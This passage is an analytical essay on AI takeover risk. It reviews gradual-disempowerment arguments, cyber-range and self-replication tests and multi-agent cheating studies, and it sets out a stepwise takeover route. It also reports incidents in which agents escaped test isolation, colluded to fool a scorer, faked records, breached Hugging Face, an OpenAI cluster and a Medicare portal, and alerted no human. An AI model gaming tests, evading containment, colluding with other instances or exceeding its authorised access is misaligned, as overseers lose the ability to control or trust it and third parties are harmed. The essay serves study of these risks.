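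Military targeting raises the same problem with lives at stake. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, as Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Anthropic, whose model Maven reportedly used, says a human makes the final decision. That may well be true, and many officers working in parallel might each have had a reasonable amount of time. But the faster the list of targets grows, the closer the human decision comes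 to simply approving the machine's output.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turn this kind of delegation into a general argument about how humanity could lose control without any sudden takeover. It goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, voters and audiences.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another.
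3. Whoever keeps humans in a role that AI does better loses out to competitors, so the replacement continues even where people dislike it.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to them.
5. Losses in one area weaken people's influence in the others. For example, those who have lost their economic power find it harder to win a political fight.

The scenario doesn't require an AI that seeks power or any single breakthrough. The argument is strongest at the third step, which describes something familiar. A trading firm that required human approval for every order would soon lose all its business.

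Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, interpret it, organise and fight back, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology that opens a door, leaving people to decide whether to walk through it. He expects so much conflict over AI that the upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", could arrive before the technology does, simply because people believe it is coming.

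Jedlička is right that the argument leaves out resistance. Local opposition, for example, helped to stop data centre projects in early 2026, though this is a small case. But resistance doesn't always work. It has to overcome competition between firms and between countries, and a country that refuses to use AI in its army may worry more about its neighbours than about AI. The possibility of resistance makes the outcome harder to predict, but not necessarily safe. Another objection is that AIs which faithfully served their owners would leave those owners in control. That would be little comfort to everyone else, and the objection holds only if the owners can still tell what their AIs are doing.

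Delegation weakens a defence that worked in nearly every failure above, though it wouldn't by itself put one machine in charge. Maersk, the Ukrainian power companies and the Minnesota waterworks all fell back on staff who could do the job by hand. Once an organisation has dismissed those people, or they have gone ten years without practice, nobody knows how to use the manual override.

### What the machines need from people

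A machine intelligence would in turn depend on people and physical supplies. Data centres need electricity, cooling, spare parts and chips. The most advanced chips come mainly from TSMC, whose largest factories are in Taiwan. Those factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A large transformer for the power grid can take more than two years to deliver. People in many countries do most of the work of providing these things, and much of what they know isn't written down where an AI could read it.

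Without human maintenance, most of the processors in a large computing cluster might run for years, but the power grid would probably fail long before they did. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant work by staff. About 200 of the interruptions came from faulty processors or their memory. If each of those had been a permanent loss, the cluster would have lost about 8% of its processors a year and still had around two-thirds of them after five years. The grid needs more regular attention, because gas plants depend on fuel deliveries and storms bring down power lines.

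People still do repair work such as fixing a transformer in the rain, and robots have taken over little of it so far. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, or one for roughly every 750 employed people in the world. Most repeat a narrow task in a factory designed around them. Amazon had more than a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, mostly moving goods across flat floors. In 2025, makers were shipping thousands of humanoid robots, which could in principle use human tools and climb stairs.

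The number of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2024. At that rate, it would take about 77 years to reach one robot per worker. If the number doubled every year, it would take less than ten. An AI would need to replace only the people who keep it supplied with power and chips, but their suppliers have suppliers too, and it's unclear where that chain ends. Better AI could speed up the design of robots and improve their skills, but people or machines would still have to build the factories.

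Until then, an AI that seized the world's electronics would have to keep a very large number of people alive, at work and reasonably cooperative. This dependence protects people less than it seems to, because people work for employers they have never met, and an AI with money could hire repair crews through ordinary companies without the crews knowing who was paying. Crews who found out could refuse to work, but they would risk losing power to their own homes, hospitals and water pumps, which would be on the same grid.

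## Controlled experiments: what AI agents can do across networks

No AI has yet hired people to maintain its own power supply, but researchers can test some of the earlier steps, such as whether an AI agent can take over an unfamiliar network, copy itself to other computers, or work with many other agents. Unlike people investigating a worm, experimenters usually know what resources the agent had, because they chose them. Most disagreement about the results is about those choices.

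### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds "cyber ranges", networks of computers that exist only as targets. An agent gets a starting point and a goal, then works without human help.

One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from exploring the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. With a budget of ten million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 by February 2026. Opus 4.6 got further with a larger budget. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps.

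AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. This seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system is the closest of these tests to an attack on physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

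Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because three successes in ten fit a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The improvement since 2024 is much too large to be luck, though. A long chain of steps also turns small differences in success per step into large differences in how often a model finishes. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model would need a 96.3% chance per step to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4% to finish six in ten.

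Both ranges were easy in important ways. Their designers had built in a route to the end, the agent started with a foothold inside the network, and AISI notes that the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route, and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it has separately managed corporate, management and research sections, and the goal was to gain administrator control of the research section. The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

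| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs. Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, but the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is very large. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

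The test conditions favored the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse this kind of work. A setup error also gave them more access to internal systems than the researchers intended, although they still had no login details. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether they could break in from outside. The range ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to its alarms. One built-in Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

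Zero Energy differed from a real network in some ways that favoured the defenders, such as having no careless employees and no forgotten old equipment. It may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

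The most important gap in these experiments is the lack of a security team. Slammer infected nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes, but an alert team would have 15 hours to notice an intruder that needs that long. Tests by the security company Irregular suggest that AI models are getting better at breaking in faster than they are getting better at avoiding detection. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on avoiding detection, up from 51%. All of its attacks on fully hardened targets failed.

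Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Both judgements seem right. The test covers gaining access and a narrow kind of control over computers, but it ends before anyone tries to take the computers back.

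### Copying a model and keeping it alive

An AI that takes over a company's network is still running on its owner's computers. If the owner switches those off, the takeover ends unless the AI has copies running elsewhere.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI models could replicate themselves. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion. The researchers gave each model software for running commands and told it to replicate. Llama produced a separate running copy in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%.

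This was less dramatic than it sounds, because the model's files were already on the machine and copying files is routine for a computer. At two bytes per parameter, the Llama model takes up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can move in about 19 minutes. The experiment showed that a model could handle the installation and fix problems along the way, but it left out nearly everything that would make a copy hard to remove.

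AISI's RepliBench, a set of tests from April 2025, covers more of the replication process, which it divides into four parts: getting money and computing power, getting hold of a model's parameters, starting the model on new computers, and keeping it running there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 test families, and on 9 when the researchers counted only the hardest versions.

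That 50% is a generous measure, because a model passed a task by succeeding at least once in ten tries. If p is the chance of success on a single try, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^10. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time would therefore score just over 50%. Allowing ten tries is fair if failure has no consequences, but too generous if the first failed attempt alerts the cloud company. The models had particular trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

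By December 2025, two leading models had success rates above 60% in the institute's replication tests. The institute had seen no model try to replicate without instructions, and it thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Network results since then suggest that newer models would do better on the technical parts of replication, but the ability to break into a research company may not help a model with other tasks, such as paying a monthly bill.

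Survival is harder than copying because a copy has to keep paying for hardware and avoiding detection. If a copy needed eight specialised processors at $2.50 an hour each, it would spend $480 a day, or about $175,000 a year, so $10,000 in stolen funds would last three weeks. It would then have to earn more, or steal more without anyone tracing the theft. The company renting out the processors may also notice odd traffic, a false name or a rejected payment. A copy with a 90% chance of surviving each week has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a year.

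A population of copies could survive even if each copy was short-lived. As in the epidemic model of self-improvement, the number grows if each copy sets up more than one successor, on average, before somebody shuts it down. Passing each part of RepliBench separately doesn't establish whether an AI's copies would average more than one successor, because that also depends on how quickly cloud companies and police react.

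Access to the model's parameters also makes a large difference. An agent running on Claude or GPT normally sends requests to a model in a company's data centre and can't access the parameters. Anyone can already download an open-weight model without stealing it. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC expects open models with hacking ability comparable to Astra's during 2027. The remaining difficulty for those models would be to keep running.

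### When the model suspects a test

The finding that no model tried to replicate unprompted is reassuring only if models behave the same way when they think nobody is testing them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though less well than people could. Test settings often contain clues, such as tidy files, convenient tools and an implausibly well-timed opportunity to misbehave.

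How much it matters that an agent suspects it is being tested depends on what the test measures. An agent that takes over a network has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test. An agent that fails may have been unable to do the task or may have held back. Suspicion is a bigger problem in tests of behaviour because it could bias the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks researchers are watching, or badly because it thinks the hospital in the exercise is imaginary.

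Making tests more realistic creates risks. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest tests and later tightened internet access and added live monitoring. Zero Energy ran without internet access, which protects outsiders but makes the test less like an attack in which the agent could look things up or ask someone for help.

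### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

An AI made of many instances would also need them to act together. Experiments with groups of agents test parts of this ability, but most use ordinary office and programming tasks rather than attempts to seize anything.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether agents copy each other's cheating. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents could honestly report the fault or accept a failed test, or they could cheat by writing code that made the faulty test pass.

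When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the team experiment, agents could read a record of code their teammates had submitted. Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then changed the label on the same cheat to find out what the agents were responding to. Agents copied it far more often when the record marked it as accepted. But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Rejecting a cheat removes the apparent permission to copy it, but still leaves agents with a method that works.

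The largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one persistent cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

The 44% and 2% figures are weaker evidence of copying than the label experiments, because Vaid didn't assign most of the cheating neighbours at random. The planted cheat had only six neighbours, while 11% of a network is more than 20 agents, so many of the early cheats must have had another cause. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%. On a second problem, which made up about a third of the network data, no agent cheated.

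The choice of model mattered even more. Of the 20,111 agents, 16,129 ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It may have recognised the exercise, since the problems come from a public benchmark, but the result at least shows that copying a teammate's cheat isn't inevitable.

Bad behaviour can evidently spread among instances without any of them planning it. The agents shared a method, but each used it to pass its own test, which falls well short of a common goal. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, against 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the habit didn't pass on well. A warning from an honest agent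 kept cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without one.

### Teams compared with single agents

Vaid's agents had separate tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of agents working on one job with a single agent doing the same job. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all instances of the same Claude model. They had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average.

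The program couldn't both stay within the budget and catch 95% of sepsis cases. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program that stayed within the budget could treat at most 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases. Catching 95% would have cost an average of at least $1,445 a patient. The researchers called the share of sepsis cases the program caught the safety score, so this score measured which of the two goals the agents gave up.

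Teams gave up more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, but no more than about 5 for two less capable ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A model's gap on one task therefore does not reliably predict its gap on another.

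Much of the trouble in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, which also affects people in groups. Each programmer looked after its own part, and teams were less likely to test the finished program. When an agent did notice that the program was missing patients, the agent was less likely to fix the problem. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less in the news task. Another Claude model judged the behaviours from transcripts.

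Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everybody. The researchers tested only Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement, and chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap. Even so, nine instances of one model, with the same stated goals and no reason to compete, made different decisions from one instance working alone.

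The agents in the next study did have a reason to compete. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each user a separate agent and compared the group's results with those of one coordinating agent that served everyone. Their 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a queue for releasing software, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and bookings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could communicate:

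| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, urgent patients booked and others rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as to pay more so that others could pay less. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

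The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

In the group orders, users' agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had read the message only 47% to 67% of the time when it committed. The rest of the time, it acted before reading its messages. The speed of light played no part, because all the agents shared one small simulation. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for simply rerunning them.

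More communication sometimes hurt performance. In the clinic, where agents could already see shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams that could also send messages scored 70%, compared with 81% for teams that couldn't.

A coordinator has an advantage here because it sees every request at once. The scenarios also made compromise necessary, and no agent had to deceive a defender or act in secret. The results still undermine the assumption that connected instances will automatically behave as one mind. Both sets of teams fell short of the conditions for acting as a single agent. Srinivasan's teams shared their goals but didn't keep to the main one, and Paliskara's often had the information somewhere in the group but didn't use it in time.

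Poor teamwork among agents isn't much protection against harm. Agents that copy each other can all do the same damaging thing without a plan, though it might look planned from outside. Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents with a shared task caused real harm in the Hugging Face incident.

The failures also look fixable, at least on a small scale. With better instructions, the Opus 5 clinic teams reached 95%, compared with the coordinator's 84%. In the computing task, Claude teams with a leader that ranked jobs by value beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not when there were sixteen. An AI trying to run a million instances would have to make such leadership work in a group more than 60,000 times larger than the sixteen-user one.

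## Incidents: AI agents acting on real systems

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, about 1,200 agents that it had intended to work alone began working together without permission. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the closest publicly known case to many instances of an AI acting together across real systems.

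Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts published on the same day in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found in the agents' records. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's version.

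### Stuck on an impossible test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing power to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do.

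Some of the exercises probably can't be done. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises that agents later discussed with each other were among them. Stuck agents looked for other ways to pass and got around the isolation meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other. On 8 July one of them left a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on this improvised message board.

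The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. Most of what they did next was an attempt to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

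### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent calling itself PHASEONE[big] appeared. It had the same exercise as the board's founder and far more budget left. The founder sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] began assigning three kinds of work: replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring.

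While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The group therefore had some hierarchy, but other agents sent most of the assignments, and PHASEONE[big] didn't lead the attack on Hugging Face.

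The agents also invented rules. They used "HOLD" to tell others to leave a shared resource alone and "VETO" to block a plan. In one case, an agent wanted to upload a backup of a file whose owner had stopped responding. It looked up what the group had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, waited for objections and went ahead. The owner later came back and thanked it. In another case, an agent proposed something riskier and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

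Other agents ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's jobs, and OpenAI concluded that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents started cryptographically signing important messages. At least one other agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

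Some experiments could make the agent that ran them fail its exercise. For example, an agent might crash its own target program to find out whether the system would replace it with the group's easier version. If the system didn't, the agent couldn't get the original back and would almost certainly fail. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run these experiments.

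One agent went ahead after another agent asked whether it accepted "permadeath". A second promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours, but gave in when another agent argued that the information would help hundreds of others. A third tried to force its own system to restart and never posted again. The other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

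Volunteering was less selfless than it sounds, because many of the volunteers had already seen their flag, expected the scorer to fail them for it, and so had little to lose. But agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own exercises, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents free-riding on others' work. In the controlled experiments on shared computing budgets, by contrast, many agents never did anything.

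### The attack and how it ended

The agents targeted Hugging Face to find records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent accessed files on one of Hugging Face's servers, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period left their other work to join in. Over the following days, they ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

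Many agents noted in their reasoning that this was outside their assignment. One hesitated, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. No agent alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so.

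At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think some outside process ended their runs. The shutdown probably wasn't a response to the attack, because OpenAI's security alert came a week later. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Agents then went back to OpenAI's internal network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. An alert that day finally led the company to begin shutting down the test runs. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it.

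### Compared with the singularity picture

The incident is most informative about whether many instances can act as one agent. These instances had a common purpose, even though they had different exercises and nobody had told them to cooperate. They also shared information so quickly that hundreds of agents were working by noon on a discovery made before dawn. They were less consistent at making decisions together, as the 40-second veto shows. Their common purpose was also narrow, since an agent that was sure of passing its exercise would have had no obvious reason to attack anybody.

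The agents spread from OpenAI's test machines to an application that someone else was running on the cloud service Modal, then to Hugging Face, and then deeper into OpenAI. That is worrying because the test was meant to stay contained, but these systems are a tiny part of the world's electronics.

The agents controlled some servers for a few days, then lost control of them. Several of the agents that Hugging Face locked out didn't seem to realise what had happened. One guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. An agent determined to keep its access would presumably have behaved differently, so the incident is poor evidence about whether these models could have kept control if they had tried.

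The agents never operated physical machinery such as pumps or power equipment. They ran on processors that OpenAI paid for, and they stopped when OpenAI's runs stopped.

Self-improvement was missing too. The group got better at its work over four days because agents built tools for each other and passed on notes before their budgets ran out, but the underlying model stayed the same. However, OpenAI found that probing the test infrastructure and sending unauthorised messages had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded at least some of the probing. The behaviour of earlier agents therefore helped shape a later model, although no person or AI set out to produce one with these habits.

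### More than halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave the most alarming assessment. As Mother Jones reports, she wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". A typical incident from the earlier period involved a single agent editing a test so that its own code would pass. She was worried about what another jump of the same size would bring, and the route she had in mind runs roughly like this:

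1. Agents set up a hidden operation on an AI company's own computers.
2. They compromise the security systems that would otherwise find it.
3. They draw in newer and more capable models as the company builds them.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the hidden group in effect controls how it develops new models.
5. Governments and armies have come to depend on those models by then, and the group can seize power.

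She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. The route avoids one of the main obstacles to a takeover, since people would keep supplying electricity, chips and repairs to what they thought was an ordinary company. Redwood Research argues that even agents that care only about their current task could help with the early steps, for instance by leaving a lasting foothold for later models to use.

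The 50% figure is hard to interpret, though, because it reflects one expert's sense of how far things had moved, and nobody knows how difficult the remaining steps are. The first two steps depend on hiding from people, which the agents in July barely tried to do. Cotra replies that they could easily have tried if they had been worried about human investigators instead of a scorer, but the transcripts can't show whether that is true.

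*Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio's essay in Cybernetic Forests, blames the people who set up the test. Salvaggio argues that OpenAI turned off the safeguards, gave the models exercises with no solution and no way to quit, and left them a way out. OpenAI's findings support much of this. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI also hadn't been running its monitors on the original test, and it says its current ones would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

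Salvaggio also objects to the phrase "1,200 agents" because this was essentially one model run 1,200 times. He is mostly right about the facts, but they aren't clearly reassuring. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less useful as checks on each other than different models would be.

The computer scientist Cal Newport is sceptical for a different reason. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, he argues that when an agent chains together thousands of unsupervised steps, the result will often drift from the original goal. He warns that the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that models are trained on a lot of science fiction about rebellious machines. He first explained the swarm as ordinary delegation within a few programs, but corrected this after reading the METR findings.

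Newport's warning should lower confidence in the more dramatic quotations, such as those about sacrifice. It has less bearing on what the agents did. Hundreds of them kept working on the scorer after they had a way to produce every flag, and the attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of what the accompanying text meant.

Rao describes a dispute between people who see an early machine civilisation and people who see an ordinary security failure. The two views are more compatible than they seem. Impossible exercises gave the agents a motive, poor isolation gave them the opportunity, and their ability explains how far they got. The security specialist Joshua Saxe told Scientific American that companies had run tests like this for years, and that the change was in how capable the models were. OpenAI had also trained the research model to work in teams, and it thinks the unauthorised messages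 grew out of that training. That would help explain why the agents cooperated, though their cooperation was still effective.

### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. This was too much for three people to read in six days, so they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to have AI agents read it for them.

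Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often accepted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators noticed no lies, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The main research model was unavailable, so they couldn't question or rerun it. At least 96 of the transcripts contained entries the agents had faked, apparently as small tests of a method for fooling the scorer.

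These problems affect some findings much more than others. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators looked for the agent behind each of 100 randomly chosen messages and estimate that their transcripts cover well over 95% of the board's activity. The figures on motive are less reliable, because they come from an AI reader whose labels nobody had time to check carefully. It labeled 97 of 100 agents that joined at the peak as wanting information about the scorer, and 21 as wanting to help their peers.

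OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July and so excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own cluster. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after somebody has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR need AI companies' goodwill to keep their access. The problem remains even though the investigators took no payment and published much that embarrassed OpenAI.

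### A wiki full of answers

An earlier group of OpenAI agents made similar use of DseWiki, a public German-language website about programming that hardly anyone had edited for years. According to independent researchers whose findings Nolan describes, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to it over roughly two months, sharing answers and tips on cheating. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

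The agents seem to have been doing timed research tasks in which they could read the internet but weren't supposed to write to it. They had plenty of time for the first question and sometimes only about a minute for each later one. Many agents had identical tasks, so one that had finished could tell the others which questions to expect. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent posted a backup page for the others to find.

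The edits stopped abruptly after visitors from OpenAI's network looked at the site, but the company didn't confirm the episode until Reuters reported it in September. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI regarded it as another example of misbehaviour it had already described in its research, whereas the Hugging Face breach had compromised the security of two companies. The wiki case is still useful evidence because the agents' tasks had nothing to do with hacking. It suggests that agents will also pool their work in other settings if they find somewhere to leave messages and benefit from doing so.

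### The Medicare portal

A single internal OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website. It was researching medical spending in the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

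While pursuing an ordinary research question, the agent gained access to the server but not much control over it. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or kept its access. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* adds that the non-public material included aggregate statistics and file names.

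The response was slow at every stage, and a more ambitious intruder could have done a great deal in that time. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but it didn't tell the agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Its email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

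### A spying campaign with people in charge

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The human attackers chose the targets, split the work into harmless-looking pieces and told Claude that it was helping a security firm test defences.

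Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude also made things up, sometimes claiming to have found login details that didn't work or presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Outside security researchers complained that the report contained too little technical detail for anyone to verify it.

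A shortage of skilled staff limited human attackers in the past. This campaign suggests that the shortage may already be easing for anyone who can direct a few hundred agents. It provides little evidence about whether an AI would choose to attack anyone.

### What incident reports can show

One well-documented incident has made it hard to doubt that instances working on separate tasks can organise themselves without instructions, though that doubt was reasonable before 2026. The problem also extends beyond one company. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

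Incidents are much weaker evidence of how often something happens. If an event occurs at random and observers see it exactly once, the expected number over the same period could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, a range of more than 200-fold. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are not 700 independent observations, because they were reading each other's messages.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then no more than 6% of the agents that OpenAI launched ever used the main message board, but over 90% of those active on it at the height of the attack took part. Neither figure is the chance that an agent in an ordinary office would join a similar attack.

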